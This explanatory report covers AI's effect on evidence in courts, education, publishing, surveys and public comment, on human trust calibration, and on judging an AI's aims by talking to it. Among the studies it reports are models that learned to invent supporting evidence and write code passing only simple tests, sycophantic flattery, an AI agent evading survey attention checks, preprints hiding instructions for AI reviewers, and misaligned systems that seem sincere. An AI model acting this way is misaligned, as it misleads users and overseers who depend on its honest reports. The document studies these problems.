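| Judge's written reasons | Show that the judge considered the parties' arguments | Make the judge deliberate | A judge issues them through a procedure laid down by law |

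A text can become weaker evidence even if its writer didn't use AI, because readers can't rule out that they did. The writer's development suffers only if AI does the thinking, and the damage may take years to appear. People may also learn only later that a text or a signature isn't what they thought. In 2022, fans paid $599 for copies of a Bob Dylan book sold as hand-signed. The signatures looked right, but when fans compared photographs, they found that a machine had made them.

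A remedy can restore one of these functions and lose another. An oral exam shows what a student understands, but it gives no practice in constructing and revising a long argument. A chatbot that teaches by asking questions might help the student learn, but it won't show an examiner what the student can do alone. When one essay served for both teaching and assessment, teachers didn't have to agree on which mattered more. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to restore the value of texts as evidence first, because assessors notice its loss at once. They support this with examples rather than data.

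### Photographs and recordings in court

In US federal courts, a party who wants to play a recording for a jury needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is, under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Testimony from a witness who knows the speaker's voice is usually enough, so a father could vouch for a recording of his daughter. Voice clones make such testimony much less informative.

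Photographs are just as important in everyday disputes over damaged cars, spoiled food or faulty goods. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of this kind and had six image generators recreate each one from a written description. They asked 136 adults without forensic training to judge 20 images each, half of them real. Four AI models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, judged all 1,400 images.

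| Source of the image | People's "synthetic" verdicts | AI models' "synthetic" verdicts (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

People called about 50% of the images from the last two generators synthetic, compared with 35.8% of the real photographs. Tan and colleagues describe the results for these generators as indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%. However, the likelihood ratio was about 1.4, which is better than guessing but far too low for a court to rely on.

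The AI models made the opposite kind of mistake. None of them called a real photograph synthetic, so a flag from one was strong evidence that an image was fake. But if the forger had used the best generator, a model's acceptance of an image was almost no evidence that it was real. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 photographs, 50 of them from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. At these rates, an average model would flag three of the fakes and no genuine photographs, while people would flag 24 fakes and 340 genuine photographs.

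The models' stated confidence was also misleading. It averaged between 6.4 and 6.8 on a seven-point scale, and GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 but only 29% at level 7. People were better at knowing when they might be wrong, and their accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7.

People also rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases or crooked text, which are common on real receipts too. But they sometimes noticed that a scene made no sense. All four models had accepted a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together. People and models made different mistakes, so using both would catch more fakes, though most people and most models were wrong about the same 15% of images.

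The participants were not judges or jurors, and they had no witnesses or case files. They also knew that some of the images were synthetic, which a claims handler usually doesn't know. Newer AI models may be better at detecting synthetic images, as they have been with portraits, but newer generators may also produce images that are harder to detect.

This experiment measured how easily a fake could pass, but it didn't measure how often people submit one. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked federal judges whether anyone had challenged a photograph, video or recording in their cases as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said yes, according to the May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which considers changes to the federal rules. Ten of those 15 saw no need to change the rules, while 55% of the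 judges who had never faced such a challenge wanted a change.

A count of challenges leaves out every fake that nobody questioned. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's false audiovisual evidence led to the indictment of an innocent person. The details came out only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has established that AI produced the material. The case still shows that false recordings can lead to an indictment without being tested.

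In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided against proposing a deepfake rule because courts had seen so few disputes, but it is keeping a draft, Rule 901(c), ready. Under the draft, a party who claims that AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they succeed, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. For a recording, a witness who recognises the voice would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, since a good fake could have fooled the witness.

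The first step protects against the liar's dividend, because a defendant could not force an expensive inquiry just by saying "deepfake". The committee also notes that judges can already stop lawyers from telling a jury, without any basis, that a video is fake. But the first step could also defeat an honest person who has been impersonated and can't afford an expert.

The draft would also move attention away from how a recording looks or sounds. According to Brinsa, the committee's reporter suggested eight facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, a gap in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Brinsa counts at most two of these that a person could see or hear in the item itself. At the committee's October meeting, a policy lawyer from OpenAI said she did not believe science would provide a way to detect AI images in the future.

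The US rules may not change soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers openly AI-generated analysis that a party offers without an expert witness. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says it could not take effect for more than three years. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of rules on AI evidence and deepfakes in November.

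Judges write texts as well as assess them. Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges in one survey had used an AI tool for their work at least once, most often for legal research. The figure is approximate because only 112 of the 502 judges selected responded, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Judges quoted in Northwestern University's *AI and Authenticity in Courts* disagree about drafting opinions with AI. Some think handing over the writing could weaken deliberation, while others think AI can make an opinion clearer without replacing the reasoning. The survey measured AI use rather than its effect on deliberation, so that harm remains a prediction.

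### Take-home essays and oral exams

A take-home essay was reasonable evidence of understanding when most students had nobody to write it for them. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) tested whether take-home work was still reasonable evidence at the University of Reading in England. They submitted GPT-4's unedited answers to take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers. The markers raised no concern about 94% of the submissions, and graded the submissions as a whole about half a grade band higher, on average, than those of real students.

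This loss of evidence was measured, though only in one subject at one university and with a model from 2023. A good mark on such an exam no longer distinguished a student who understood the material from one who had copied the questions into a chatbot. A university that keeps the exam also harms honest students, whose marks now look worse beside those of classmates who cheat.

Some teachers have gone back to oral exams, which still provide good evidence if the student has no hidden access to a chatbot. But at 20 minutes each, examining 200 students takes almost 67 hours. Marking 200 essays might take as long, but a teacher can do it at any hour and a colleague can check the marks later. Oral exams may also understate what students know if they are nervous or still learning the language.

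An oral exam doesn't replace what students learned by writing. The best evidence that relying on AI can reduce learning comes from mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 during practice sessions. Students who used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Students had little reason to notice the problem during practice, when their results were improving.

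Universities face a harder version of the same choice with doctoral degrees. A mathematical proof used to show that its author understood it, but AI can now write many proofs. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe a proposal to award PhDs mainly for expertise that candidates demonstrate in a rigorous oral defence, even if AI produced the results. Candidates would still have to learn the material, but a thesis would no longer have to be their own original contribution.

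### Polished papers and their reviewers

Editors who receive more papers than they can read closely may use the quality of the prose as a first guide to the quality of the research. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues tested this cue in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They examined about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and used software to estimate which authors had written with AI.

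Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with signs of AI, they were less likely to. Authors also posted 24% to 89% more papers after they began using AI, depending on their field and background. Editors therefore have more papers to sort, and complex writing is a less useful cue for sorting them.

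Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language often disguises weak science. Their data support this only indirectly, because publication measures what reviewers accept, and some reviewers may have rejected sound papers for sounding like a chatbot. The software must also have misclassified some authors. The reversal is good evidence that editors should stop treating elaborate prose as a sign of merit, but weaker evidence about how much poor science AI has produced.

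Losing good prose as a cue could make publishing fairer. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The change was larger among researchers in countries where English is not the native language. Good prose had always been evidence of a researcher's command of English as well as their care, so editors who judged merit by it would have put these researchers at a disadvantage.

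A written review is also a cue, since editors take it as evidence that an expert has read the paper. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues (2024) estimated that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. When an AI-assisted and an unassisted review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had received an AI-assisted review. The researchers compared similar papers rather than assigning AI-assisted reviews at random, so part of that difference may have another cause.

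Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection software, later estimated that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. Some authors already expect AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour suggest that journals may stop trying to find out how authors wrote their papers and judge only whether the results are new and useful. That policy would be sensible if journals only collected results, but reviewing also trains researchers to find mistakes, and a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a verdict gets less of that practice.

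### Survey answers from nobody

Researchers who run surveys online can't see who is answering, so they include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" on a particular line. These checks catch careless people and simple bots. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent, run mostly on OpenAI's o4-mini, that fills in surveys while playing a consistent character. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

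If 95% of attentive people pass the same checks, AI agents are very slightly more likely to pass than people are. Westwood also tried questions that AI can answer easily and most people can't, and the agent responded as if it didn't know the answers. It matched its written answers to the education level of the character it was playing, and could infer which result a researcher hoped to find and produce it.

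Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false AI responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would have been enough because the leads were small. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is 15 respondents, so any small group of false answers could reverse it, whether or not AI wrote them. AI matters because it can produce false answers for about five cents each, when a survey might pay a person $1.50.

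The experiment shows that an agent can get through the checks, but not how many already do. There is better evidence that real people use AI to answer. In a study by Simone Zhang and colleagues, about a third of participants from one online survey service said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by recruiting people at random from postal addresses, but this costs far more than an open online survey. Doctoral students often can't afford it, though a national polling organisation may be able to.

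### Comments from the public

US government agencies must invite public comments before they change most regulations. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies generated about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not consented. One college student submitted about 7.7 million against repeal, using invented names.

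None of this needed a language model, and it left traces that analysts could find. Most of the comments followed templates, so a comment in a person's own words was still a sign that somebody had cared enough to write it. Ryan Singel of Stanford University studied about 800,000 comments with unique wording and estimated that 99.7% opposed the repeal.

AI removes that sign as well. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme and submitted them through the government's website. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted there. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and asked it to disregard them. People who later tried to distinguish his comments from human-written ones did no better than guessing, although GPT-2 was a very weak model by current standards.

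Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that how much harm this does depends on what the comments are for. If an agency wants information and arguments, a sound point is useful whoever wrote it, and the main harm is the time it takes to read millions of other comments. If it wants to know how many people care, the comments have lost most of their value. Checking commenters' identities would stop people from using strangers' names, but it wouldn't show whether a commenter had thought about the proposal or just clicked a button that made an AI tool write to the agency.

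AI could also take away people's chance to take part in public decisions. An agency might one day use a language model to predict citizens' views instead of asking them, which would leave citizens without a say even if the prediction were accurate.

### Who pays for the replacement

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on an author's reputation and university. This is a prediction, but an experiment from before ChatGPT shows how much reputation could matter. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with a little-known colleague. When only Smith's name appeared on it, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 65% when only the colleague's name appeared and 48% when no name did. Hiding authors' names would remove some of this advantage, though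 many authors first post their papers online under their names.

Editors can easily check a reputation, but newcomers need time to build one, as freelancers without work histories have found in hiring. Personal acquaintance is even harder to get. An editor who trusts only papers from people met at conferences excludes researchers who can't afford to travel, including many whom AI had just helped to write good English.

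Courts could create a similar gap. If a recording's history matters more than its content, Brinsa expects whoever holds that history to have the advantage. A company with its own security cameras can produce the original file and a log of everyone who opened it. A tenant may have only a compressed copy of a video that a neighbour forwarded, and under the reporter's suggestions, the lack of an original could count against the video.

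Other replacements require a different skill. According to Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, one publication now accepts story proposals from reporters only by phone because AI-written ones had overwhelmed it. The calls again give editors some evidence of what a reporter knows, at least until voice agents improve, but this puts good writers who speak badly on the phone at a disadvantage.

The people who lose a chance to learn may have the least influence over what replaces the old way of working. Hospitals are adopting AI systems that write doctors' notes, and they judge these systems by how accurate the notes are and how much time they save. But writing notes also gave trainees practice in combining scattered observations and committing to an assessment. A hospital that counts only finished notes will record an improvement, and any loss of skill may appear only years later, when the trainee has to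 make a diagnosis without help.

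## Why do people misjudge how reliable an AI's answers are?

Most people who use AI assistants know they are dealing with an AI, as a trainee does when asking a chatbot for help with a diagnosis. But they still have to judge whether the answer is right, often on a subject they know little about. For that they need calibrated trust, which is trust that rises and falls with the assistant's actual reliability.

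Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who believes 95 are right trusts it too much. A user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right trusts it the right amount overall, but still can't tell which 20 answers to check. Mark Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between what AI models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). They use "discrimination gap" for how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

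To tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, a user needs a cue that appears more often with the right ones. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) applies psychologists' models of how people judge one another to AI systems. As in the lens model, the cues users rely on most may not be the most valid.

### Honest non-signals

People learn something about experts from how they answer. A doctor who explains a rare disease fluently has probably studied it, and one who gives up her lunch break to explain it probably cares about the patient. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that AI assistants have some of the same qualities, but that these don't indicate the same things as they do in a person. An assistant is fluent because language models learn to predict likely words, and its false answers are as polished as its true ones. It is helpful because developers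 trained it to be, and it seems disinterested because it earns no commission.

Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals" because the assistant really has them, but they don't indicate the knowledge or goodwill that they would in a person. People have learned to discount claims that take little effort to make, such as advertising slogans, but a clear, specific answer looks as if it took effort. The assistant also has no obvious motive that would put the reader on guard.

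This differs from deception because the assistant isn't faking anything. A cloned voice gives a false impression of who is calling, but a fluent answer really is fluent, and the reader's mistake is in what they infer from it. Maynard also distinguishes the idea from automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine's output, even when other information contradicts it. A pilot with automation bias knows that the advice comes from a machine and fails to check it. Maynard claims that conversation with a chatbot triggers judgements of character that people developed for one another, even in users who know they are talking to software.

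*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) makes a similar comparison with industrial automation. Factory operators learn a system's limits through training, standard procedures and repeated checks of its performance, whereas a chatbot user may have had no training and sees a well-written reply to the first question. Gulati and Oliver are also less willing to call chatbots disinterested. They suggest thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople whose goals are set by the company that runs them, and point to plans for advertising in ChatGPT. If an assistant favours an advertiser's product, its apparent disinterest is misleading rather than an honest non-signal.

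Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If it is right, people will believe fluent AI text more than equally fluent human text, hedging will reduce the difference, and people will notice flattery less when it comes from AI. The effects should be weaker when users know the subject, compare several sources or get clear feedback about errors. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a mistake.

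The best evidence on fluency predates ChatGPT. Maynard cites a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues in which statements that were easier to process seemed truer, even to people who knew facts that contradicted them. Later research found that explicit warnings did not remove the effect. What impresses readers also depends on what they have learned to expect. According to *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026), someone who equates science with technical vocabulary will take jargon as a sign of reliability.

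Fluency can still help a user choose between assistants, since one that writes nonsense is probably bad at other tasks too. But if an assistant writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, the user can't use the quality of its prose to judge whether a particular answer is correct.

### Speed and the appearance of confidence

People who hear a quick, firm answer tend to think the speaker is sure of it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), Clara Colombatto, of the University of Waterloo, and Stephen Fleming tested whether people judge machines the same way. They first asked participants to find a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. The participants then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used the same method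 to generate both agents' choices and response times, so the robot was no more accurate or faster than the person.

The 113 participants in the first experiment gave the robot an average confidence of 54 and the person 46. Faster choices seemed more confident in both cases, and speed mattered slightly more for the robot. Later experiments changed the task or the description of the machine:

| What the agents did | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
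|---|---|---|
| Found a pattern, at human speed | 54 | 46 |
| Found a pattern, at machine speed | 64 | 52 |
| Found a pattern, with only a label to tell them apart | 57 | 48 |
| Chose the country with the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
| Named the emotion on a face | No overall difference | No overall difference |

People may expect machines to be good at detecting patterns but not at reading emotions. To test whether such expectations could produce the illusion, Colombatto and Fleming showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the algorithms equally accurate, but participants still judged the one with the better record to be more confident, at 59 compared with 55. Expectations can therefore cause the illusion, though this difference was smaller than those between people and machines on the same visual task. A few minutes of watching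 an algorithm may create a weaker expectation than years of hearing about computers.

The illusion also affects what people do. In another experiment, 52 people could change their answers after seeing an adviser's choice. When the adviser disagreed with them, their odds of switching were about four times as high if the adviser was an algorithm rather than a person, even though the advice was equally accurate.

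These agents only chose between options and didn't write anything, so the size of the effect may be different for chatbots. Speed is probably a poor cue to a chatbot's accuracy, because it depends partly on the length of the reply and the company's computers. Earlier experiments nevertheless found that people trusted slow predictions less than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but more when they came from a person.

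### Longer explanations and lists of sources

Steyvers and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's confidence in answers from language models. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A person who can talk about a subject at length has usually learned something about it, but a language model can write a long explanation whether or not its answer is right.

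*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer came with sources or the explanation was inconsistent. A long, smooth and consistent explanation that gives readers nothing to check may therefore only make a wrong answer more convincing.

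Citations can also raise trust merely by being there. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted chatbot answers more when the answers included citations, but five citations had no clear advantage over one. People trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than those with accurate ones, so at least some readers must have noticed that something was wrong. A citation is weak evidence until the reader opens it and finds the claim there, because a chatbot can attach a real source to a claim the source doesn't support.

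### Warmth

Developers can make an assistant seem kinder without changing the information it draws on. Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) tested two social cues with 617 people in *Tricking into Trusting?*. People rated ChatGPT as more benevolent when it displayed its answer as if typing it, although the typing display is not evidence of benevolence.

It is less clear that warmth makes people believe false answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined whether people ended up with the right answer after a chatbot gave them a wrong one. A warm style made no clear difference (p = 0.347). Participants' existing attitudes mattered more. Those who trusted chatbots more did worse, and those who knew more about them or were more confident did better.

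### Trick questions as a test

Some users test a chatbot to find out how reliable it is. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. The participants held 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday use, and often failed to find the faults they expected. On average, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a fault.

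The University of Maryland paper *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* explains that many users tested chatbots with trick questions and assumed a chatbot was reliable if it gave no bad answers. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A user might confirm that a chatbot won't explain how to make a bomb and still miss a subtle social bias in its other answers.

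Answering a few test questions correctly is some evidence that an assistant is reliable, but usually not much. An assistant that gets 1% of answers wrong will answer five questions correctly about 95% of the time, and one that gets 5% wrong will do so about 77% of the time. Five correct answers are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely from the better assistant. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake by the worse assistant, the user would have to ask 59 questions. The questions also have to resemble those the user will later rely on the assistant to answer, and the user has to recognise a wrong answer.

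It can be rational to trust a chatbot more after finding a fault in it, for example if someone expected ten bad answers and found only one. Participants' trust may also have risen because they used a helpful chatbot, rather than because they tested it. But those who trusted the chatbot most at the start were less likely to flag problems, so they may have learned the least from the exercise even though they had the most to learn.

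### How approval can reward a convincing manner

An assistant's manner comes partly from its training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and choose the one they think is better. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. This works if people can recognise the better answer, but otherwise a wrong answer that looks right earns as much approval as a correct one.

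In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this effect on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. They gave human judges a few minutes to assess each answer. After training, judges approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming tasks. The models had learned, for example, to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. The models were small by today's standards, and the judges had little time, though many users are also short of time.

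Training an assistant on people's approval can also make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. Maynard cites 2024 research by Sharma and colleagues in which both human judges and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

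Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged answers on mathematics and medicine from versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases. But in about three quarters of these, the assistant changed a wrong answer to a right one. In the rest, about 15% of all cases, it changed a right answer to a wrong one. A change to the right answer may still show that the assistant gives in to pressure, but it doesn't harm the user in that instance.

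People have fewer opportunities to check personal advice. In results first released in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers better and were more willing to use it again. If developers train models on such ratings, they will reward the behaviour that misled the users.

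Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured whether people thought they were in the right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, and whether they intended to do anything about the conflict, such as apologising. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how it influenced them. A user can therefore agree that a chatbot is biased and still accept its flattering account of a quarrel.

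### Learning from feedback

People may judge an assistant's reliability better when they can see its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the conditions compared below, the adviser was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

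Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The figures measure how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

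| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad adviser, but 61% still followed it when they were unsure, so its arguments evidently mattered as well as its record. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, compared with 17% for a message that only stated the wrong answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

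Feedback also made students more likely to accept wrong advice from an adviser with a good record. When the adviser had been right four times, 67% of the students with feedback gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust tends to start high and fall when people see mistakes, but these figures suggest that a good record can raise it too. Even when trust based on a record is well calibrated overall, it can lead people to accept a reliable adviser's occasional mistakes.

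Students could sometimes detect a false answer without feedback. In their first conversation, they knew nothing about the adviser's record. When it disagreed with them on a question they felt confident about, they accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% if it was false. When they were unsure, they were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. This fits Maynard's expectation that knowledge of the subject protects people, but it doesn't help someone who consults an assistant because they lack that knowledge.

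The results count against Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion, and in *The Decision to Verify*, knowing more about chatbots also helped. Neither result rules out the subtler influence Maynard has in mind, such as an assistant changing how an expert frames a problem.

In the first two experiments, participants were warned that the "advisor" might be wrong but were not told that it was AI. A fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers directly, and participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A good record also increased trust in the AI more than trust in the humans.

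In another experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people responded strongly once they knew whether a chatbot's answer was correct. They rated their willingness to recommend the chatbot at 3.32 on average after a correct answer and 1.60 after an incorrect one. The experiment also tested several indicators of how factual an answer was likely to be, and the type of indicator made no measurable difference to these ratings. People no longer needed the indicators once they knew the truth, so this result doesn't show that the indicators were useless.

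### Trusting too little

High trust in an AI system isn't necessarily a mistake. The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment got only 49% of the questions right on their own. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, a student who ignored it would get 41 fewer questions right in every 100. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even though it was more accurate than a human forecaster. The participants in *The Decision to Verify* also relied too little on the chatbot when it was right, and those who trusted it more did better on those questions.

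A general warning to doubt AI, like a warning about deepfakes, would prevent some errors and cause others. Users would gain more from an assistant that sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that adjusting explanations to match a model's internal confidence narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. Suppose an assistant says "I'm fairly sure" with 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, an answer with the phrase has about a 92% chance of being right, compared with about 36% for an answer without it.

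Hedging helps users judge an assistant's answers only if it hedges more when it is wrong than when it is right. Displaying a weak system's confidence can even do harm. People working with a classifier less accurate than the average person made better decisions when they could not see how confident it was.

Developers may also have little incentive to make their assistants sound less sure. Gulati and Oliver argue that stating an assistant's limits and error rates could reduce users' trust by weakening the illusion of competence. If people choose the assistant that always sounds certain, or rate its answers higher, training on approval could remove the hesitation that would help them recognize when to check an answer.

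## Can overseers learn an AI's aims by talking to it?

A user deciding whether to check an answer has to judge only that answer. Developers and auditors also have to judge the AI system's aims. Here, a system's aims are the outcomes its behaviour tends to favour across many situations, whether or not it experiences anything like wanting. Researchers call a system misaligned if its aims differ from those its developer intended.

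Developers, auditors and users judge an AI's aims partly by talking to it. They ask what it values, how it would handle a dilemma or why it made a mistake. A thoughtful, candid reply can give them the impression that it is honest and well-meaning, and that impression may affect how hard they look for problems.

### Why a sincere manner is weak evidence

A person's apparent sincerity is some evidence of honesty, partly because a lie could damage their reputation. Lying also takes effort, since a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent with known facts and remember it later. People also share many of the same risks. For example, an engineer who hides a fault in a bridge may have to drive over it.

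Emotions can add to this evidence. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti imagines a driver stranded on an empty road. One stranger offers help with evident concern, and another offers it in a flat voice with a blank face. Most people would reasonably trust the first, because compassion usually comes with a wish to help. We also find a friend's promise to stop gossiping more believable if she seems to feel guilty, since guilt gives her a reason to stop. Chatbots readily display compassion when a user describes a problem and guilt when a user complains.

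However sorry a chatbot seems when it apologises, the conversation normally doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Unless the product saves notes or the developer retrains the model, the next user will get the same behaviour.

The other constraints on lying may be missing too. A language model doesn't tire from maintaining a false story, has no friends to lose, and may start the next conversation with no record of the last. A developer can retrain or withdraw it, but nobody knows whether that prospect restrains a model the way fear of being fired restrains an employee.

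Training on human approval weakens the evidence further, because people tend to approve of warmth, candour and modesty. Suppose that after such training, 98% of systems with the intended aims seem sincere, and so do 95% of systems with harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.03, so an overseer who put the chance of harmful aims at 10% before a conversation should still put it at 9.7% after the system seems sincere.

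This argument implies that an AI's kind manner is almost no evidence of whether its aims are good or bad. Masotti goes further and argues that most current AI systems are untrustworthy on every major philosophical account of trust, for example because they cannot act for the right reasons. But an overseer who fears a catastrophe mainly needs to know what a system will do. For that overseer, a reliably harmless system would be good enough, even if it didn't deserve trust in the philosophers' sense.

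Even when questioning a human, an interviewer learns little from the person's manner, because people are poor at spotting lies. A person's word is useful mainly because of their record, their reputation and what they stand to lose. An AI's lack of these is a bigger problem for overseers than its lack of cues such as a nervous voice.

An evasive or hostile conversation would be more informative than one in which the system seems sincere. In the example above, 2% of systems with the intended aims and 5% of those with harmful aims fail to seem sincere, so such a conversation should raise the overseer's estimate of the probability that the system has harmful aims from 10% to about 22%.

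### Checking answers and repeating questions

Conversation also produces statements that an overseer can check, so the evidence comes from the check rather than from the AI's manner. If a coding assistant reports that its program passed every test, the overseer can run the tests. If it states that it would refuse to falsify a company's accounts, the overseer can send it such a request.

Overseers have good reason to keep asking an AI questions, but the answers help them learn its aims only when they imply something observable. A claim to care about people's wellbeing implies very little that anyone could test quickly. If an assistant refuses to falsify accounts in one test, overseers still don't know what it would do with a different request or a more persistent user.

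Overseers can also ask a model the same question 3,000 times in fresh conversations, changing a word here and there to find out what the answer depends on. An interviewer can't do this with a suspect, who would remember being asked before. If the model gives a revealing answer once in 1,000 conversations, a single conversation will almost certainly miss it, but 3,000 have a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer.

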